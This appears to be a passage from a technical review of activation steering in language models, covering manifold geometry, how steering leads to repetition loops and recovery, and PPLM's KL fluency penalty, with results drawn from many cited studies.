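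They recorded activations at layer 28 of 32 and reduced them to 64 dimensions. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop, with Monday next to Tuesday and Sunday. They steered from one day to another along two routes. One followed the curve, and the other was a straight line between the endpoints, which cuts across the inside of the loop. For each route, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along it and averaged the resulting next-token distributions over 16 prompts.

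Probability moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

To put a number on this, the researchers drew a second curve through the model's unsteered output distributions. At each point of a route they measured the Bhattacharyya distance from the steered distribution p to the nearest distribution q on that curve,

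d(p, q) = −ln Σᵢ √(p(i) · q(i))

and accumulated it along the route. The distance is zero if the two agree. If q is certain of Tuesday and p is split evenly between Tuesday and Friday, it is about 0.35. Over the four tasks, the straight line accumulated on average 2.8 times as much distance as the curve.

They also ran the test in reverse, using an optimizer to search for activations that would produce a chosen path through natural output distributions. The activations it found followed the curve better than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

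The curved route moved the activation further than the straight one but still gave more natural outputs. So the region the activation passes through matters, and the total distance it travels can't explain the damage. This is the best evidence that some unusual activations lead to unusual outputs.

Part of the curve's advantage is built in, however, because it passes through the average activation for every answer along the way, and those activations should give nearly natural outputs almost by definition. The distributions cover only the answer tokens and a single category for everything else, so the experiment didn't measure the fluency of text. The straight line also runs only between two averages, whereas strong steering often pushes an activation far beyond the average for its concept.

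The result also didn't fully hold for a closely related model. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each route's accumulated distance, and lower values mean more natural outputs. Absolute values aren't comparable between the two studies.

| Task | Wurgaft and colleagues: line | Wurgaft and colleagues: curve | Oozeer and colleagues: line | Oozeer and colleagues: curve |
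|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 |

In the later study, the two routes are almost equally natural, and for months and ages the line is slightly better. But steering often failed in that study. At the end of the route, the target was the most likely token in only 29% of weekday pairs and 42% of letter pairs. For weekdays, fewer than 5% of the points along either route had any weekday as the most likely token. Oozeer and colleagues attribute this to the reduction to 64 dimensions, since the intervention changed only that part of the activation and left the rest unchanged. If steering along neither route produces the target, comparing the routes is weak evidence about the manifold.

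They also tried a route of their own, found by training a small network to reproduce distances between output distributions. It accumulated a distance of only 0.0085 on weekdays and 0.046 on months, both much lower than for the line or the curve. On letters and ages it did worse than either, with 0.035 and 0.53, though it gave the target more probability on every task. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because this route replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation while the others changed only 64 dimensions. They claim only that a low-dimensional approximation to ordinary activations can be useful for steering, not that a smooth activation manifold really exists.

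*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes in a setting where the correct output is a known curve. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of random whole numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match that distribution, so its output directly shows its estimates of the mean and standard deviation. When the standard deviation is fixed at 100, the activations for different means lie on a curve.

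The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 toward a mean of 500. Halfway along the straight line toward the average activation for 700, the estimated mean was about right, but the distribution was much too wide. Along the curve, the standard deviation stayed near 100. A related method, which follows smoothly changing classifier directions instead of the activations themselves, also kept the width roughly constant, but only between 300 and 500.

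It is tempting to conclude that the later layers misread the intermediate activation. But Sarfati and colleagues describe this intervention as acting on the last layer, after which only a normalization and the output matrix remain. Leaving the normalization aside, the logits halfway along a straight line are the average of the logits at its ends. If those followed the two normal curves exactly, the average would be

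−½ · [(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (2 · 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²) + constant

which is a normal curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. The straight line would have worked perfectly. The extra width must therefore come from the normalization or from logits that don't follow a normal curve, perhaps for numbers far from the mean. In either case, an intervention can distort the output with no later blocks left to mishandle anything.

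### The same length in a different direction

If the damage to fluency depended on distance from ordinary activations, a push in a random direction should do at least as much damage as a steering vector of the same length. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any low-dimensional set of activations, so nearly all of the push leads away from the set. A steering vector computed as a difference of means connects the averages of two groups of ordinary activations, so it probably runs partly along the set.

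Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared the two on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with 50 concepts. They computed what they call the capacity of a direction, which is how strongly the output logits vary when the activation moves a small step that way:

capacity(v) = √(vᵀGv)

G is a matrix computed from the layers after the intervention and the current next-token probabilities. For a step of length α along v, the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions is approximately ½α² · capacity(v)². This estimate closely tracked the measured divergence in tests with 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128.

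At equal length, difference-of-means vectors had 90% more capacity than random ones. Because the divergence grows with the square of the capacity, they should shift the next-token distribution roughly 3.6 times as much. The output was also sensitive to only a small effective number of directions, between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions vary with the context.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the later layers mishandle unusual activations in general. In most directions, an activation can move far from its usual value with little effect on the output. The later layers respond strongly to changes in only a few directions, and steering vectors align with these directions more than random vectors do. Some of the additional change in the output is the intended effect of steering, so a larger KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean more damage.

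Shafran and Geva also examined which tokens gain probability. At the highest strengths that kept average fluency at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, about 94.5% of the probability gains went to tokens already among the top 2.5% for that context. This was true of both steering vectors and random directions. In Llama and Mistral, substantial gains outside this group appeared only at strengths of 10 or more, when fluency was below 0.6. In Gemma and Qwen, the gains mostly stayed inside the group even at high strengths.

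The top 2.5% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary contains about 3,200 tokens, most of which would be poor continuations of any particular sentence. Still, the results for Gemma and Qwen suggest that a model can lose fluency without giving much probability to tokens that were nearly impossible before.

Shafran and Geva measured fluency only on texts steered with difference-of-means vectors, and applied the resulting thresholds to random directions too. Their results show that direction strongly affects how much the output changes, but not whether a random push harms the text less than a difference-of-means push of the same length.

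### Ordinary activations that are wrong for the prompt

An activation can also produce a wrong answer without being unusual. At the end of Wurgaft and colleagues' route from Tuesday to Friday, the activation is the average for questions whose answer is Friday. The model's output there is close to a natural distribution, so the accumulated distance barely increases. But the output is wrong, because the question in the prompt has a different answer.

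Steering can make a sentence ungrammatical even when the later layers work normally. For example, it might replace an activation that leads to "of" with one that would normally lead to "carrot". Normalization can have a similar effect by erasing information about the prompt.

A strange output doesn't prove that the activation behind it is strange, because the unsteered model produces similar outputs when its evidence conflicts. In another test, Sarfati and colleagues gave the unsteered model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Straight-line steering also produced an overly wide distribution.

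To separate the explanations, an experiment could replace an activation with an ordinary one from an unrelated prompt, chosen to be as far from the original as the steered activation is. It could then compare the fluency of text generated with the replacement and text generated with steering. If both were equally disfluent, leaving the manifold would explain little. None of the experiments above made this comparison, so the claim that off-distribution activations cause the loss of fluency remains plausible but untested.

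Whether steered activations leave the model's normal range affects which penalties can work. If an activation is within that range but wrong for its context, a KL penalty can correct for it, but a penalty on distance from the activation manifold can't, and neither can a diffusion model that pulls activations back toward the manifold.

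## How a disturbed model falls into repetition, and when it recovers

A model that writes "carrot" where "of" belongs could still finish the sentence and carry on normally. Under strong steering, it often repeats "carrot" instead and soon writes little else. By then, it may hardly matter whether the first mistake came from an off-distribution activation or from an ordinary one that was wrong for the prompt, because the model now computes its next prediction from text that includes the wrong word.

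### From one wrong token to a loop

Strong steering moves most of the next-token probability onto a few tokens, so the model soon outputs one of them. Attention heads, the parts of the model that draw on earlier tokens, can then copy it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that continue earlier patterns. If token B once came after token A, these heads make B more likely when A appears again. For example, if the text contains "the cat sat on the mat", a later "the cat" makes "sat" more likely. This is normally useful because names and phrases often recur. But after "carrot carrot", A and B are the same token, so each "carrot" makes another one more likely.

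In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raises the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even one repeated token can start this reinforcement. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repetition usually reinforces a sentence more strongly when its initial probability is higher. Steering raises the initial probability of the tokens it promotes, so it may also make the model more likely to get stuck repeating them, although these experiments didn't involve steering.

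*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a direct test in two spoken-dialogue models. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not occurred before, and counted how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. The more often they inserted it, the more often the model repeated it.

Steering and copying reinforce each other because both raise the same logit. In the earlier example, where the sentence requires "of" and "carrot" starts at one in a million, suppose that every earlier "carrot" in the text also adds 1 to its logit (an arbitrary figure). The probability of "carrot" is then:

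| Earlier occurrences of "carrot" | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | < 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

At α = 3, a stray "carrot" is unlikely at any one position, but the chance that it appears at least once in a hundred such positions is about 79%. Five occurrences are enough to make "carrot" more likely than "of", whereas it would take 14 without steering. A steering strength that looks safe for a single prediction can therefore produce a loop in a long text.

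In most set-ups the steering also continues while the copies accumulate. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered the verb tense of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at every generated token, and found that degeneration depended on how long the steering lasted as well as on its strength and location. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes changing the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, on the grounds that repeated steering can amplify itself from token to token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, found that properly trained vectors could outperform vectors acting on the whole sequence even when they acted on only a few prompt tokens.

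*A Coin Flip Per Token* suggests another mechanism for repetition, in which steering suppresses the continuations the model would normally prefer and the model repeats itself instead. The two mechanisms can act together, because any phrase the model falls back on also enters the context, where the model can copy it.

### Inside the loop

Most detailed studies of loops use unsteered models, so applying their results to steered models is an inference. This inference is more convincing for how a loop continues than for how it starts, because the steering vector adds a new cause for loops to start.

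Loops are common even without steering. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to 50 characters each and had Pythia models continue them. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. They then provoked the same loops by writing the repeated phrase twice in the prompt.

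The output was identical in both conditions, but the model's probabilities differed. Mahaut and Franzon tracked the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are and is zero when one token is certain. Entropy was low from the start in natural loops, while in provoked loops it started higher and dropped sharply after the second cycle.

Attention heads also behaved differently in the two kinds of loop. In Pythia 1.4B, two heads promoted repetition in both, but in natural loops they peaked only after two cycles, when the text contained a pattern to copy. Many other heads contributed a little to the natural loops, while some heads counteracted the provoked ones. Copying heads therefore seem to reinforce a loop that something else has started, which under steering could be the steering vector. This evidence is indirect, because the method translates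 each head's output into token predictions and doesn't test what happens when a head is removed.

Feed-forward layers may be involved as well as attention heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) examines neurons in these layers that are associated with repetition. In Gemma 2B, the layers with the most of these neurons partly overlapped with those with the most induction heads, but in Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 3B there was no strong match.

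As a loop develops, attention narrows to the most recent text. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning, using 700 arithmetic and logic tasks that tend to cause loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looped on 56% of them. When a loop began, entropy dropped toward zero, and the activations for the same token in successive cycles became almost identical. Attention went mainly to the last 128 tokens and to the opening tokens, which attract attention almost regardless of their content. As repetition filled the recent text, that text received a growing share of attention.

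Before the models began repeating text verbatim, they often wrote differently worded sentences with much the same content. Duan and colleagues built a detector that recognises this phase from the activations. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of the loops, on average at least 36 sentences before they began, but it gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal texts.

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why loops are stable. In models with rotary position embeddings, a common way of representing word order, the attention score between the current position t and an earlier position i depends on the query q(t), the key k(i) and the distance between the positions.

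s(t, i) = f(q(t), k(i), t − i)

Suppose the text now repeats every P tokens. Then q(t) ≈ q(t − P) and k(i) ≈ k(i − P), while the distance is unchanged, so

s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

Once text is repeating, attention brings in nearly the same information as it did one cycle earlier, so the model makes nearly the same prediction. This still holds when the same αv is added at every token, because the addition is also the same in every cycle.

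Xu and colleagues also tested the explanation with a program that detects a loop during generation and deletes the repeated ending from the stored keys and values, so that the model can no longer attend to it. This lowered the share of runs that looped by more than 90 percentage points. It is the best evidence here that recent text sustains the loop, since the program doesn't change the model's parameters.

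Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream at successive points in a repetition loop. They mostly used vision-language models and triggered the loops with images or prompts optimised to cause them. Their method located the signs of repetition in layers 0 to 3, whereas on ordinary text it selected layers 9 to 18. Text with legitimate repetition gave results similar to those for ordinary text, so repeated words alone don't explain the difference.

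Weakening selected coordinates of the residual stream at the chosen layer reduced the loop rate from 85.5% to 28.5%, averaged over eight combinations of model and attack. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zhang and colleagues also replaced selected coordinates with their values from a normal run, which ended 80% of the loops. Replacing the same number of random coordinates ended 40%, so much of the effect may come from any disturbance to the loop. Copying values from an attacked run into a normal run spoiled the output but didn't create a loop.

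These early changes probably help sustain loops caused by attacks, but loops caused by steering may start elsewhere. An attack enters with the input, so it passes through the first layers. A steering vector is usually added at a middle layer, so it can affect earlier layers only through the tokens the model has already written.

### Measurements during steering

A few studies have measured attention or entropy during steering, but none of them tracks both from the first wrong token into a repetition loop.

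Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, added a steering vector r to the queries, which attention compares with the keys of earlier tokens. For two earlier tokens i and j, this changes the difference between their attention scores by

(λ / √d) · r·(k(i) − k(j))

where λ is the steering strength and d the number of dimensions in the head. Attention therefore shifts toward tokens whose keys align with r, whether or not they are relevant. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering moved attention from these to less informative ones, and large shifts became more frequent as λ grew.

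Luo and colleagues studied lost accuracy in reasoning and retrieval, not loops. Steering the residual stream also changes the keys, values and feed-forward outputs as well as the queries, so its effect is less clear-cut. Still, if steering draws attention away from the prompt, the model has less information that could help it return to the subject.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies directions in activation space that track how surprising the latest token was. Steering toward low surprise lowered the entropy of the model's next prediction, and steering toward high surprise raised it. The tokens in a repetition loop are unsurprising, so they could lower entropy further in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

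Whether strong steering causes repetition depends partly on the model and the layer. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B produced repetitive text, while some other models produced incoherent text that often mixed languages. The perplexity of Gemma's output fell from 39.8 to 25.1 as the steering grew stronger, so a penalty based on likelihood would be small for these loops. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that strong steering was more likely to cause repetition when applied in later layers.

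*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B continued Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from its own output for hundreds or thousands of passages, while steering made the prose calmer or stormier. One stormy passage ended in a long run of the word "sailors". A judge model rated 50% of passages as degenerate without steering and 65% with ordinary steering. Those figures include passages that wandered from the story or turned into chatbot replies, so they don't measure looping alone. But incoherence, the category that includes the "sailors" passage, increased most under ordinary steering. Loops would probably have been more frequent without the researchers' repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared.

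### Restarts under steering

Sometimes a model recovers while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions while steering them toward unrelated topics. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, often with a recognisable meaning. The researchers added one feature's vector at every generated token, at a strength where first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

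In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was steered toward body positions while answering a question about how to calculate probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The steering still had some effect, since the second attempt included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law of optics.

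Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of responses. The judge counted only restarts that the text stated explicitly, so these figures exclude silent recoveries.

In McKenzie and colleagues' controls, unsteered models never restarted in 7,892 responses, so restarting wasn't simply default behavior. It also didn't depend on sparse autoencoders, because vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia titles gave a success rate of 3.6%, though in only 278 responses.

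To look for a mechanism, the researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero cut the restart rate by about a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the success rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features of similar activity did not lower the restart rate, which was 7.9%. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to restarting, but most restarts happen without them. About half of them were at least as active on matching answers, so they aren't clean detectors of off-topic text.

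The researchers had selected these features using the same 38 questions, so they repeated the test on 20 new ones. They describe a 30% to 45% reduction in successful recoveries, but in their table the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8% when all 26 features were removed, a reduction of about a quarter. Each condition had fewer than 240 responses, so the drop was from 12 successes to 9.

Another control tested whether the model must detect the steering in order to restart. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening of a steered answer and let it continue. The copy restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In comparable steered runs, the model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the unsteered copy, because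 selecting long off-topic openings excludes runs in which the steered model restarted early. Even so, off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a restart, and ongoing steering makes the new attempt less likely to succeed.

In these cases the model recovered from writing about the wrong subject, not from a loop. The researchers also used a mild repetition penalty throughout, so the experiment shows little about whether a model can leave a loop unaided.

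### What decides between a loop and a recovery

Steering strength has the clearest effect on recovery. When McKenzie and colleagues varied it for Llama 3.3 70B, restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength. They were rarer under weaker steering, which leaves little to correct, and under stronger steering, where the text degraded into repetition and fewer attempts succeeded. Recovery is therefore least likely at high strengths, where a fluency penalty would be most useful.

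The evidence on model size is mixed. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest of the five models, but Gemma 2 27B stayed below 1%, and the models also differ in architecture and training. The researchers steered the Llama model 41% of the way through its layers and the others at 48% to 62%. They chose the earlier layer for Llama partly because it gave clearer restarts, and they suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. Xu and colleagues found that larger unsteered models went longer before looping, but Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between size and looping across about 30 unsteered models.

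The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, restarted more often after training on examples of self-correction, but the proportion of restarts that helped stayed the same.

On-topic text in the context makes it easier to stay on the subject. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 cases of recovery. With steering on and no on-topic text to continue from, the answers scored 8.7 for relevance. When they supplied an on-topic opening as long as the model's own corrected text, the steered continuation scored 30.4. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement, and that the rest might come from the wording of the correction or an internal mechanism. Selection could also explain part of the improvement, because the paper defines a recovery as a restart that improved the answer. The 54.5 may therefore be an average over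 successes only, while the score for supplied openings includes failures.

An instruction can also help a model recover. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Degenerate text in the context makes further degenerate text more likely. In the *Typhoon* experiments, 82% of new passages were clean when the previous ten were clean, but only 28% were clean when all ten were degenerate. Wei and colleagues found that constantly steering away from degenerate text made no detectable difference. Rejecting degenerate passages before they entered the context cut their share by a factor of two to three in the runs with the longest context, and the reduction lasted through more than 8,000 steps. However, rejecting passages also weakened control over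 storminess, lowering the correlation between its intended and measured levels from 0.96 to 0.79.

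## Plug and Play Language Models: a KL penalty on changes to hidden states

A strongly steered model rarely gets out of a loop, so a fluency penalty has to act earlier, when the first misplaced words appear. The explicit fluency penalty on changes to hidden states goes back to Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM; Dathathri et al., 2019). PPLM protects fluency with a KL penalty and a mixing step that blends the steered and unsteered probabilities before sampling. Together they kept the text fairly readable under moderate control, but it is much less clear how much the penalty contributed.

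### One generation step

PPLM needs a loss that falls as the text comes closer to the desired topic or sentiment. For a topic, this loss uses a list of words, which for science includes "experiment" and "research". If p(i) is the steered probability that token i comes next, then

attribute loss = −ln Σ p(i), summed over the words in the list

For sentiment, the loss comes from a one-layer classifier applied to the average of the model's last-layer hidden states. To include the next token in that average, the method feeds the model a mix of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' steered probabilities.

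To write a token, the program first runs GPT-2 normally on the text so far, which gives the unsteered distribution q. It then adds a change ΔH to the stored keys and values and runs the model again, which gives the steered distribution p. The full loss is

loss = attribute loss + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

with λ = 0.01. The program computes the gradient g of this loss with respect to ΔH and takes a step against it:

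ΔH ← ΔH − α · g / ‖g‖^γ

The step size α acts as the steering strength, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, computed separately for each layer. After three steps for a topic, or ten for a sentiment, the program runs the model once more to get the final steered probabilities.

In the released program, Uber's *run pplm* (2019), the changed keys and values stay in memory for the next token, so the changes accumulate. The program recomputes q from scratch each time without any of these changes, so the KL term penalizes their accumulated effect, not just the latest change. When steering text toward a topic, Dathathri and colleagues limited the changes to the five most recent tokens because this gave more fluent text.

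For sentiment, γ is 1, so dividing by ‖g‖ gives every step length α in each layer, whatever the size of the gradient. The KL gradient is part of g, so the penalty can turn the step toward a direction that disturbs the output less, but it can't make the step shorter.

### How much a weight of 0.01 can do

Suppose the words in the topic list have a total probability of Q before steering, and steering moves all the probability onto them while keeping their relative proportions. The attribute loss then falls from ln(1/Q) to 0, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to ln(1/Q). With a weight of λ = 0.01, the KL penalty cancels only 1% of the reduction in attribute loss.

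In the earlier two-token example, where "carrot" starts at a probability of 0.1 and "bread" at 0.9, the full loss keeps falling until "carrot" is practically certain. With λ = 1, the loss would be lowest when "carrot" has a probability of about 0.48.

So at its published weight, the penalty can do little to stop the target words from dominating the output. It could matter more for changes that disturb the output without making the target words more likely, because no gain offsets the penalty. Taking only a few small steps, along with the second safeguard, is presumably what keeps the target words from dominating.

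### Mixing the steered and unsteered distributions

After the last step, the program combines the two distributions in a weighted geometric mean:

p_mix(i) = p(i)^w · q(i)^(1−w) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and w is the weight on the steered distribution. Dathathri and colleagues found that values of w from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 without steering and 0.5 with it. Before division by Z, its value is 0.5^0.9 · 0.001^0.1, or about 0.27, at w = 0.9, and about 0.022 at w = 0.5. If there is only one other token, and steering lowers its probability from 0.999 to 0.5, the first token's final probability is about 0.33 at w = 0.9 and 0.03 at w = 0.5. The table also includes a token that steering raises from one in a million to 0.5.

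| Weight w on the steered distribution | Final probability, if 0.001 unsteered | Final probability, if one in a million unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mixing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Mixing at the recommended weights makes a badly misplaced word less likely, but often still likely enough to appear within a few tokens.

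Mixing amounts to taking a weighted average of the steered and unsteered logits, so with w = 0.9 each token keeps 90% of the logit change from steering. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where steering multiplies each probability by exp(αM), this is the same as lowering α by 10%, so mixing would offer no better trade-off than weaker steering. Mixing might do better in a real transformer, where strong steering can erase information about the prompt. The unsteered run keeps all of that information, and mixing brings some of it back.

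Mixing can repair only so much. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) describes a related experiment that mixed a simple statistical model of a text's style into a language model's logits. With *Don Quixote* as the style, perplexity was 43.4 without mixing, 21.1 at a style weight of 0.1, and over 1,500 at 0.8.

As a last precaution, PPLM samples only from the ten most probable tokens. This removes many unlikely tokens, but not those that steering has pushed into the top ten.

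### Control and fluency on GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. They generated 420 texts per variant for seven topics and 90 per variant for positive and negative sentiment. People judged whether each text had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The researchers measured perplexity with an older model, GPT.

| | On topic | Fluency | Perplexity | Right sentiment | Fluency | Perplexity |
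|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Unsteered, with resampling | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Steered | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Steered, with resampling | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Topic control raised relevance from 11.1% to 46.9%, with a fairly small drop in fluency of 0.21 points. The effect on fluency varied by topic. Steering toward military subjects raised it slightly, from 3.61 to 3.67, but steering toward space lowered it from 3.63 to 3.08.

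Sentiment control reduced fluency much more, from 3.54 to 2.79, while raising accuracy from 19.3% to 39.6%. Perplexity barely changed, so it didn't reflect the drop in the raters' fluency scores. When the target was clickbait headlines, fluency fell from 3.46 to 2.85 and relevance didn't improve (36.3% without steering, 33.3% with it).

The settings also differed, so sentiment may not be inherently harder to control fluently. For sentiment, the program took ten steps of size 0.03 instead of three of size 0.01, changed the keys and values of all earlier tokens instead of the last five, and used w = 0.95 instead of 0.9 (0.8 for religion). The step sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the two versions normalize the gradient differently, but the other differences all tend to make the intervention stronger.

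Resampling recovers roughly 60% to 70% of the fluency lost to steering. The program generates ten texts, discards the most repetitive ones based on the average of distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, then keeps those that score best on the attribute. This raised the fluency of steered text from 3.39 to 3.52 for topics and from 2.79 to 3.29 for sentiment. However, resampling also improves unsteered text. When both are resampled, steered text still scores 0.16 points lower for topics and 0.36 lower for sentiment.

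For sentiment, resampling without steering gave higher accuracy than a single steered attempt (41.5% against 39.6%) and better fluency (3.65 against 2.79). Steering was worthwhile for this task only when combined with resampling, and the combination raised accuracy to 73.7%.

### What the KL term contributes

Both steered variants in these tests used the KL penalty and the mixing together, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped.

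In an appendix, only the step size α varies, with "The potato" as the prompt and science as the topic. As α rises from 0.0001 to 0.04, the text moves from potatoes as food to research on potatoes, and it becomes more muddled but stays readable. At 0.05 it starts repeating "experiment" after one sentence, and at 0.1 it does so within the first sentence. Other samples already looped at 0.03. So, even with both safeguards on, three to five times the usual step size for topics was enough to make the text collapse into repetition. The exact threshold is unreliable because these are single samples.

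At a step size of 0.03, Dathathri and colleagues prevented much of the looping by updating the keys and values for only the first 20 tokens. One text that had looped on "experiment" instead described, in passable English, an experiment on how food turns into a drug. Klerings and colleagues later found that degeneration depends on how long steering lasts, which fits this result.

In the instructions for their released code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues recommend fixing repetitive output with a smaller step size, a larger KL weight or a smaller w, or by stopping the updates early. They also warn that the best settings for the main released models differ from the published ones by roughly a factor of five. Anyone who copies the published numbers may therefore be testing a much stronger or weaker intervention than intended.

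The nearest thing to a sweep of the KL weight comes from Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*. They trained a small GPT-2 to turn structured data, such as a restaurant's name and city, into a sentence, and used PPLM to make the sentence more positive. These are some of their settings and the results:

| w | Step size α | KL weight λ | Output |
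|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | A normal sentence |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Mostly grammatical, but odd |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Ungrammatical and repetitive |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | Ungrammatical and repetitive |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 | A loop |

Raising the KL weight a hundredfold didn't make the sentence fluent at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.1 the sentence was fluent even with a step size of 1. Tsai and colleagues conclude that a larger KL weight helps fluency, but less than a smaller step size or a smaller w. They print only one output per setting, without scores, so this is limited evidence. It agrees with the arithmetic above for λ = 0.01, but by that arithmetic the effect should be larger at λ = 1. If their program normalized the gradient, as the released one does, that could partly explain the weak effect.

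PPLM also controlled style less well in their scored tests. It produced the right style in 32.5% of sentences meant to be positive, compared with 65.0% for a method that leaves the hidden states unchanged and multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's score. Settings that improved PPLM's style accuracy led to significantly more content errors. Dathathri and colleagues had found the reverse, with 61.1% for PPLM and 18.9% for a similar reweighting method, but PPLM had the advantage of resampling in that comparison. The task probably matters too, since a sentence that must convey specific facts leaves less room for steering than an open-ended continuation.

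### The same kind of term in prompt optimization

In *Plug and Play with Prompts*, Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a related method with and without a similar penalty. They trained a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors placed before the input, to make GPT-2 Large write in a given style. The first version of the loss contained only a classifier's score. The second added the cross-entropy between the model's next-token distributions with and without the soft prompt, which differs from a KL divergence only by the entropy of one of the two distributions.

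| Dataset | Right style, without the term | Right style, with it | Perplexity, without the term | Perplexity, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 35% | 61% | 60.3 | 25.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 42% | 57% | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| Formality | 77% | 82% | 64.9 | 24.9 |
| Toxicity | 45% | 59% | 96.6 | 26.2 |

The fluency term improved both control and perplexity on all four datasets. Without it, the soft prompts came to produce incoherent text that the training classifier misclassified as having the target style. The separate classifier used to measure style made this error less often. Adding the term raised the share of distinct words on Yelp reviews from 0.38 to 0.90, so it evidently prevented a lot of repetition. A fluency penalty therefore doesn't have to reduce control if it mainly prevents training from exploiting a flawed classifier.

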